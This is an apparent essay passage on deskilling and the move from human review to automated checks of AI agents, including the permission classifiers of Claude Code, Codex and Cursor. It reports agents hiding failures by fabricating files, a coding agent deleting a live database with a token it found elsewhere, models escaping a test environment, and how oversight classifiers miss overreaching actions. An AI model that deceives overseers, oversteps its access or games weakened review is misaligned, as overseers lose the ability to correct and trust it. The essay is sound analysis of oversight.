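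Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft manually, and these skills had held up well even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Many struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, to decide which navigation step came next, or to recognise that an instrument had failed. This is almost the reverse of the common worry that pilots have forgotten how to handle the aircraft. It also differs from what Bainbridge expected, which was that both kinds of skill would fade.

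Casner and colleagues suggested, plausibly, that pilots keep their thinking skills better if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies. Their study shows which skills were weak, but it cannot prove that automation weakened them, because it tested each of the sixteen pilots at only one point in their career and nobody had measured their skills before they moved to automated cockpits.

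Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues had the earlier measurement that Casner lacked. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), compared the work of nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

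The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall of six percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small.

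Deskilling is one explanation, but the patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The doctors were also busier. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including 734 with AI, against 795 in the first. They found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of the examinations that used AI, which is lower than their rate before they had any AI. Since randomised trials generally find that such tools raise detection, something besides the loss of unaided skill may have lowered the detection rates. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose an ability. She may have got used to waiting for the marker, in which case her skill might return within weeks if the tool were removed. The study did not follow the doctors after a return to working without AI, so its results cannot show whether they had lost the skill or only got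 used to the tool.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers, mostly early in their careers, completed programming tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without help.

Developers who had the AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scores seemed to depend more on how developers used the assistant than on whether they had it. Those who let it write the code scored worst, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or who checked their understanding as they went, did about as well as the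 developers without AI.

Because the developers were randomly assigned, the assistant very likely caused the lower average score. The comparison between styles of use is weaker, because the developers chose their own, and the curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment also covered only about an hour of learning, with a quiz straight afterwards. Still, finding errors is the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code needs most, and a developer who never learned it has no such skill to maintain. Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators applies much sooner here, since that generation may be this year's new employees.

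### Why automation can still make work safer

None of this implies that people would be safer without automation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Cockpits became far more automated over the same period. Automation accounts for only part of the improvement, because better engines, training, weather forecasting and accident investigation also contributed. But the weakening of pilots' skills has not cancelled out the improvement.

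Both things can be true because an accident needs a dangerous situation and a person who fails to rescue it:

accidents = dangerous situations × share that the person fails to rescue

Suppose that pilots flying by hand meet 100 dangerous situations in a million flights and mishandle 5 per cent of them, causing five accidents. Automation then prevents 90 of those situations, but the pilots are now out of practice and mishandle 20 per cent of the remaining ten, causing two accidents. Passengers are much safer even though the pilots are four times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation.

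With these invented figures, automation is worthwhile only while pilots mishandle fewer than half of the situations that reach them and the automation keeps preventing the other 90. If conditions change so that it stops preventing them, as when the steel supplier changed the alloy, the same rusty pilots face all 100 dangerous situations and have 20 accidents. Aviation has had decades to learn how its automation fails, and pilots have to keep proving their competence in simulators, but users of AI agents have had neither of these safeguards.

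### When tired approvals become training data

In all the cases so far, the machine stays the same while its overseer gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents, the overseer's decline could also change the machine. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by whether tasks get completed and whether users object. If users review an agent's plans carefully, their approvals help show which plans are good. If they are tired or have lost track of what the agent is doing, they may approve any plan that reads smoothly.

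A developer who treats both kinds of approval as success will then train the agent towards plans that people approve without much thought, such as confident summaries and oversimplified, easily skimmed outlines. These make careful review even harder, so the next round of approvals carries even less information. This happens whenever developers measure approval but want correct, well-scrutinised action, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, and here the weak point in the measure is the human reviewer.

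A small calculation shows how the incentive could flip. Take a sound plan that is awkward to read and a flawed one that reads beautifully. A careful reviewer always approves the first and rejects the second. A careless reviewer approves 60 per cent of the awkward plans and 95 per cent of the smooth ones. If users review a share *q* of plans carefully, the approval rates are:

sound plan = *q* + 0.60 × (1 − *q*)

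flawed plan = 0.95 × (1 − *q*)

When four reviews in five are careful, the sound plan is approved 92 per cent of the time and the flawed plan 19 per cent. When only one in five is careful, the flawed plan is approved more often, by 76 per cent to 68. The two rates cross at a *q* of about 0.26. Approvals are noisy but still push training in the right direction until *q* falls below that point, when they start to push it in the wrong one. Real approvals are surely messier, and the crossing point depends entirely on the numbers chosen. But if the mechanism works at all, declining attention can do little visible harm for a long time before its effect on training reverses.

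Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that keep her from seeing a problem. They cite experiments in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for instance by fabricating a file or replacing an unavailable source with another without saying so.

One objection is that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, in which case today's findings describe a period of transition. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating search results, and that following a many-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. They cite users' reports of failing attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also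 argue that capabilities are growing too fast for people to catch up. *The oversight paradox* makes the same point about speed, noting that the calculator took a generation to dull mental arithmetic.

The reply's case that the tools differ is stronger than its evidence of decline. Self-reports can't show how common a problem is, and connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch an agent's mistake. The argument about speed can also support the other side, because a fast-improving agent may make fewer of the mistakes its user would have had to catch.

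The 1993 experiment provides a better answer to the objection. Its participants did adapt. Those with unpredictable automation kept checking it, while those with steady automation learned to leave it alone. People adjust to the failures they experience, so adapting protects them from frequent errors but leaves them exposed when an agent fails only rarely.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and there is more evidence for its parts than for the whole. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite studies in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Training on preferences like these can plausibly reward models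 for flattering or misleading users.

Nobody has yet traced the whole feedback loop, in which tired users approve plans carelessly, agents are trained on those approvals, and their plans become easier to approve without scrutiny. One test would be to track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The loop also depends on how companies train their agents. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI systems. If that continues, it will reduce both the harm done by careless human approvals and the benefit of careful ones.

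## Why does each further step look justified?

Even an alert and careful owner may hand over another step. She may correctly calculate that checking the machine costs more than it saves, and stop checking.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to place and amend orders with its suppliers, and an employee looks at each action before it goes through. Reviewing an action pays if

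*d* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, *q* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the review. A review takes one minute of an employee who costs $30 an hour, so *c* is $0.50. A harmful order costs $10,000. The table compares the first month with a later one, when the agent has improved and the reviewer has grown used to it.

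| | First month | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 17% | 5% |
| Value of one review | $1.70 | $0.10 |
| Cost of one review | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Actions a day | 100, all reviewed | 10,000, none reviewed |
| Expected loss per action | $8.30 | $2.00 |
| Expected loss a day | $830 | $20,000 |

The catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports them for human testers early and late in a session. The other figures are invented.

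The wholesaler now loses 24 times as much a day, but that alone doesn't make the step a mistake, because the benefits grow with volume too. If each action earns $10 before losses and review, the firm's daily earnings have grown from $120 to $80,000. Each action is also safer than it used to be.

The case for dropping review depends on a low catch rate. With the improved agent, a reviewer who caught one harmful action in four would just cover her cost, since 0.25 × $2 is $0.50. The owner could therefore improve a worthless review instead of dropping it. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong output *overreliance*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also notes that a reviewer makes a similar calculation to the owner's, and skims if harm seems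 unlikely. As the agent improves, this automation complacency may therefore lower the catch rate, and the owner then sees a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

Sending the reviewer more work doesn't help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second provides more oversight but has a worse outcome. In the same paper, people labeled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. So an owner who wants to know *q* must first decide whose idea of harm to use.

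*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar model that allows for errors spreading from one unreviewed action to the next. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one of them and *β* the strength of the spreading, the cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm *h* exceeds the review cost *c*, and none otherwise. When errors can spread, it may be better to review only some actions. For an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost, the paper recommends reviewing about a fifth of its actions, because full autonomy would let too many errors build on one another. When expected harm exceeds the review cost, it recommends reviewing all of them.

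By that formula, the wholesaler should never have stopped reviewing, because an unreviewed action costs it $2 on average and a review costs $0.50. The two models give different answers because a review in *T*(*a*) removes all the harm, while the wholesaler's tired reviewer removes a twentieth of it.

### Losses that the average hides

An expected loss of $20,000 a day could mean two bad orders every day, which the wholesaler can budget for and learn from. The same average loss could also mean that nothing goes wrong until a day, about once in fourteen years, when all 10,000 orders are bad and the firm loses $100 million. Such correlated failures are a real possibility when one model takes every action, since the same misleading input can cause the same error 10,000 times. In the second case, the firm would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through its first five years without a bad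 order, and would presumably become more confident each year.

Some losses also destroy the means of repairing them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental companies. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion erased the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service. Had the backups been stored elsewhere, the same mistake would have done far less damage, so *L* depends on how a firm has arranged its systems as well as on what the agent does.

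Rental companies across the country also suffered from that deletion, though they had not chosen the agent. A firm that bears only part of a loss will count only that part. In the wholesaler's first month, a review was worth $1.70, but if customers and suppliers bear three-quarters of the damage, it is worth only about $0.43 to the wholesaler. The wholesaler will then stop reviewing, even though a review still saves all the parties combined more than it costs.

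In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole transition on the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automation, but verification depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls much less. As a result, agents can cheaply do a growing range of work that people cannot afford to check. They argue that deploying agents without verification becomes "privately rational" for firms in this range, because the firms keep the gains while society carries much of the risk.

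The model from Catalini and colleagues is theoretical, and its main conclusion depends on verification staying expensive. A cheap and reliable automatic checker would close the gap. They reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, in which case many small independent errors would become correlated. How far that happens needs to be measured, and it probably differs between a checker that reruns a calculation and one that judges whether a plan is sensible.

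### What a clean record proves

The wholesaler doesn't know *q*. It has to infer it from the agent's record, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, independently, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, which is about

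*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 actions without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At 10,000 actions a day, that rate would cause 30 failures a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But the record is only weak evidence of which of the two agents in the table the owner has. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 5,000 has an 82 per cent chance. A clean record should therefore only slightly more than double her odds of having the better agent. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 5,000 actions, she would need 15,000 actions without a failure, which would take 150 days at the original pace.

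Even that assumes ideal conditions. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on the reliability of critical software, the software must stay exactly the same, the conditions of use must match those intended for the future, and the people keeping the record must detect every failure. An agent's developer may update the model every few months, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. If reviewers also catch only 17 per cent of harmful actions and nothing else brings the rest to light, 1,000 apparently clean actions are compatible with about 176 harmful ones a day at the new volume. Some errors surface later, for instance when a supplier delivers the wrong steel, but a leaked password may not.

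The work also changes, because firms usually try an agent on easy tasks and then give it harder ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much a self-driving vehicle's record in one setting should count in another. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count as only about 120 in the new one. The ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but a record on old tasks counts for less whenever the new tasks differ.

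Clean runs add even less evidence if they resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that her tests are independent. A very long series of successes could mean that the software has no faults, or that the results are so correlated that she has in effect repeated one test. More tests of the same kind do not help her tell which explanation is right. Under the paper's most cautious assumptions, if she can rule out perfect software, further successes can eventually reduce her confidence.

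*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers often split the task into stages and give the agent a few tries at each. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four stages, and the testers want 97.5 per cent confidence that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that conclusion for a campaign of up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. An agent that can save notes, or reuse a password it found yesterday, keeps at least some of its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which testers cannot check from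 the test itself.

Gradual expansion can still be sound. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how regulators can reasonably certify an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though the type may go on to make as many flights as the Airbus A320 series, which had already made over 62 million. Regulators need confidence only that a small fleet will fly safely for its first six months or so. If it does, those months become evidence for the next six months of a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the same idea, called confidence bootstrapping, to self-driving vehicles.

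This is the best argument for taking small steps, and it also provides a test for them, which is that exposure should grow no faster than the evidence. If a wholesaler's agent has completed 1,000 actions without error and then moves to 10,000 a day, it will take ten times as many actions on the first day as in its whole record. The argument for the airliner also relies on separate evidence that the software may have no faults at all, which comes from how engineers built and checked it, and a firm that knows its agent only by its record lacks this evidence.

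### How the baseline moves

Most records include something odd that did no harm, and somebody has to decide whether it counts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied decisions of this kind that NASA, the US space agency, made before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had seen gas erode these rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion.

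Vaughan's *System Effects* calls what happened before the Challenger disaster the normalisation of deviance. Each time the engineers found damage to the O-rings, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again, then used the damage they had accepted as the standard for the next review. Sometimes a flight had less erosion than the one before, or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. They attributed damage outside the accepted range to circumstances that seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA also waived the formal requirements for the O-rings, so flying with minimal erosion no longer broke a rule.

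The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described the same drift in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that the criteria in flight reviews often showed a "gradually decreasing strictness". On one flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring, and officials took this as a safety factor of three because a ring failed in tests only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

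Feynman's account of the main engines shows that the definition of failure can also change. The original rule certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit for the blades. This removed the factor of two and allowed blades to run for as long as it had taken one to crack. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed.

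NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle had completed 24 missions without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. By itself, that record could not rule out a failure rate of about 12 per cent.

A firm with an AI agent can drift in the same way. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is allowed to open only the order files, but it opens the payroll folder to look up an address. This does no harm, and the manager notes it as an exception. A month later the agent changes a file in that folder, and she compares this with the time it only opened the folder, instead of with the rule. Each time, she can truthfully tell herself that the agent has done only slightly more than it has done safely before.

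People disagree about whom to blame for such a slide. The presidential commission emphasised flawed decisions by managers, some of whom moved to other posts or retired early. Vaughan thinks this misses the cause, because the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed that following them made the flights safe. NASA had to keep to a schedule and secure annual funding, so it did not fully analyse a problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, and at each review they passed the teams' conclusions upwards. In 2003, with different people in charge, *Columbia* broke up after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off one part of the fuel tank on a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

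Two accidents at one agency cannot show how often accepted anomalies lead to disaster. Organisations tolerate thousands of them, and the harmless ones rarely get written about. NASA also stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. So the drift seems most likely when a warning sign is ambiguous, and in those cases a run of good outcomes is a poor substitute for knowing the cause. Feynman compared relying on past success to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next.

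### Why stepping back costs more than stepping forward

When the wholesaler stopped reviewing, it saved one employee less than two hours a day. Starting again at 10,000 actions a day would take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, and cost $5,000 a day instead of $50. The firm could instead cut its volume by 99 per cent, but by then it has probably signed contracts that depend on that volume.

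It may not find 21 people who can do the job. Catalini and colleagues share Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. They describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which a firm that automates entry-level tasks also stops producing future checkers. The firm's existing experts may also turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. These are forecasts, but they fit the lower quiz scores of Shen and Tamkin's AI-assisted developers.

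Firms also rebuild their processes around the machine's speed. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 74 per cent of the leaders surveyed expected their firms to redesign or rebuild nearly half of their business processes around AI agents within four years. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, and leaders often expect more change than they manage. But rebuilding a process is harder to undo than adding a tool. A clerk who uses an agent to help fill in a form can go back to filling it in alone, but not if the firm has abolished the form and promised customers an answer within a minute.

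Competition also pushes firms to review less. Suppose an order takes 20 actions, and a wholesaler that reviews them all adds $10 and 20 minutes to every order. A competitor that reviews nothing can quote a lower price and an earlier delivery. It wins customers this month, and its losses may not come for years. The careful firm could be right about the risk and still go out of business before those losses appear. Anthropic reports that business users who let an automated check approve their coding agent's actions deliver about 25 per cent more code changes than others. Part of that difference may be because faster teams are more inclined to adopt the feature, but a manager who sees the figure will still worry about falling behind.

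Competition can favour caution too. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become one of a firm's most defensible advantages, because trustworthy results will be scarce when output is cheap. That advantage depends on whether customers can recognise a careful firm before something goes wrong. A hospital buying software can ask for test results and hold the seller to a contract, but someone ordering shelf brackets online sees only a price and a delivery date, so a careful firm has little way to show her that it is careful.

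### Firms that have stepped back

Firms don't always give in to these pressures, and some have lately given their agents less freedom. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, which asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Among respondents whose firms use autonomous agents, the share who said their firms already did so for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August, while the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

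The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with autonomous agents. A sample of 118 has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so a fall of 19 points is probably more than chance, provided the July survey had more than about 30 respondents at such firms. Senior buyers made up a larger share of the August group, but their figure also fell, from 88 to 61 per cent.

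The larger problem is that both groups selected themselves from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and different people answered each time. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month, which would be remarkably fast if firms had really changed tools, and suggests that the groups may not be comparable. The headline figure also combines firms that already allowed unreviewed changes (32 per cent in August) with those working towards it (24 per cent), so it could fall because firms dropped their plans, even if none withdrew permission.

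Of respondents whose firms test agents before release, 61 per cent said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Yet the share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment only went from 31 to 30 per cent. If firms keep a human approver but increase the volume of work without adding reviewers, the approver will probably catch a smaller share of errors.

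Other surveys don't establish whether trust in agents is rising. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025, and 15 per cent were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of 603 business leaders that July, in which 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. The VentureBeat figures are much higher, but the question was narrower and excluded firms without agents, so they do not show that trust rose between the surveys. PYMNTS (2026) found a rapid move towards autonomy, with the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy falling from 98.3 per cent in August 2025 to 63.3 per cent in November. Those percentages match 59 and then 38 people out of 60, so the sample may have been very small.

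Changes that firms have made are better evidence of retreat. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized banks have restricted their agents since experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, limiting how long they can keep working and denying them access to passwords. They are also preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. The article relies on unnamed sources, with only one source for some details, and does not cover how much work the agents still do.

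The banks' response shows that a handover does not always go forward. They acted after an alarming public failure at another company, before suffering a comparable one themselves. Banks also have unusual reasons to be careful, since they answer to regulators and handle other people's money, and their main competitors are under the same pressures. They reduced *L*, the damage a bad action can do, rather than going back to approving each action by hand. At high volume, reducing *L* costs less than raising the catch rate.

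A retreat can also weaken over time. After *Challenger*, the presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Vaughan writes that NASA set up the office without that authority, and that the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

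## How did coding agents go from asking permission to acting by default?

Handovers usually go unrecorded, because people seldom announce that they have stopped checking something. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, is an exception because Anthropic has published the changes to its permission settings and figures on how people use them. These settings determine which actions the agent may take without asking.

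A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as repairing the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the shop's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A shell command can run a harmless test or erase the customer database.

### From a prompt for every action to none

At first, Claude Code asked before every file edit and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. The developer approved or refused each request, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. She could also answer "Yes, and don't ask again", an option that Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still describes. This creates a standing rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover one program that formats code, while a broad one might cover anything written in Python.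 Since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, the broad rule leaves the developer very little to approve.

Developers could turn off all of Claude Code's permission prompts by starting it with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic warned them to use it only in isolated environments, where the agent can't reach anything valuable.

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. In auto mode an automated check, not the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic described it as a compromise between frequent permission prompts and no prompts, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July.

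On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different one. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on those plans for the computing that the check uses. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on those plans from the following week. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), last checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Claude Code still starts in manual mode when a script runs it unattended or when it is configured for US health data.

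The first change of default came less than five months after the preview, and Anthropic's advice changed too. In March it recommended isolated environments for any use of auto mode. By August it recommended only that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

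Until August, users gave up permission prompts by choice, one rule or one session at a time. Since then, new users have had to change a setting to get the prompts. Feng and colleagues argued that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, and in this case the designer made that decision for everyone who had not already chosen.

### What people did with the prompts

Anthropic's main reason for the change was approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions in a row. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

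The 97 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99 per cent of the actions that reach it.

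The contrast with plans is more informative, though it doesn't settle the matter either. A developer can reject a plan because she wants a different page layout, so many of those refusals probably have nothing to do with safety. But the refusals do show that the same users will read and object when the agent asks about something they care about. In the terms used earlier, approving a plan is guidance, while approving one shell command after another is mostly enabling work.

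Users' settings are better evidence that they wanted the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands themselves, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Few of these rules were narrow. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for Python or similar languages that allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of these may have run in isolated environments, as Anthropic advised, but the published figure does not separate them.

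*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61 per cent. Their code reviews could miss what an agent did while writing the code, since an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace of this in the finished product. Only 20 per cent of the sample logged or audited their agents' actions, so most had no routine way to find out later.

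Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

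For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee objected that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In both studies, respondents volunteered and described their own habits. People are unlikely to overstate how often they approve requests without reading them, so the true shares may well be higher.

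### How the automated check works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent in auto mode can read and search files without approval. It can also freely edit files inside the project folder, where a developer can usually restore the old version. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules for approving actions automatically, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

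Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work on a program). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete several of them. The classifier compares this command with her request. The request was vague, the deletion would be permanent, and she may have meant only the copies on her own computer, so the classifier should block it. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

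The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. Removing the results protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. The classifier therefore has less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

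The check works in two stages, and the second makes it more convenient but less safe. On its own, the fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first flags, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent. But in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

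Anthropic's competitors have made similar changes. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it needs approval only to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. All but 720 stayed in the sandbox, and in manual mode each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way by itself, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

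The code editor Cursor also has an Auto-review mode, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, they argue that people stop reading prompts after seeing enough of them.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check reviews | Most shell commands and web requests, and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
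| What it can read | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions | The action in context, and files in the workspace |
| Reported blocking rate | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Status | Default | A setting | Default for new users |

The blocking rates can't be used to rank the checks, because each check reviews a different selection of actions and a high rate could mean either more danger or more false alarms. The tools differ more in how they handle actions that nobody reviews. Codex relies on the sandbox to contain them, while Claude Code's auto mode relies more on the classifier, although users can add a sandbox.

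OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the software, since the sandbox keeps the same limits. But the swap also hands over to an AI the reviewing that a person used to do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

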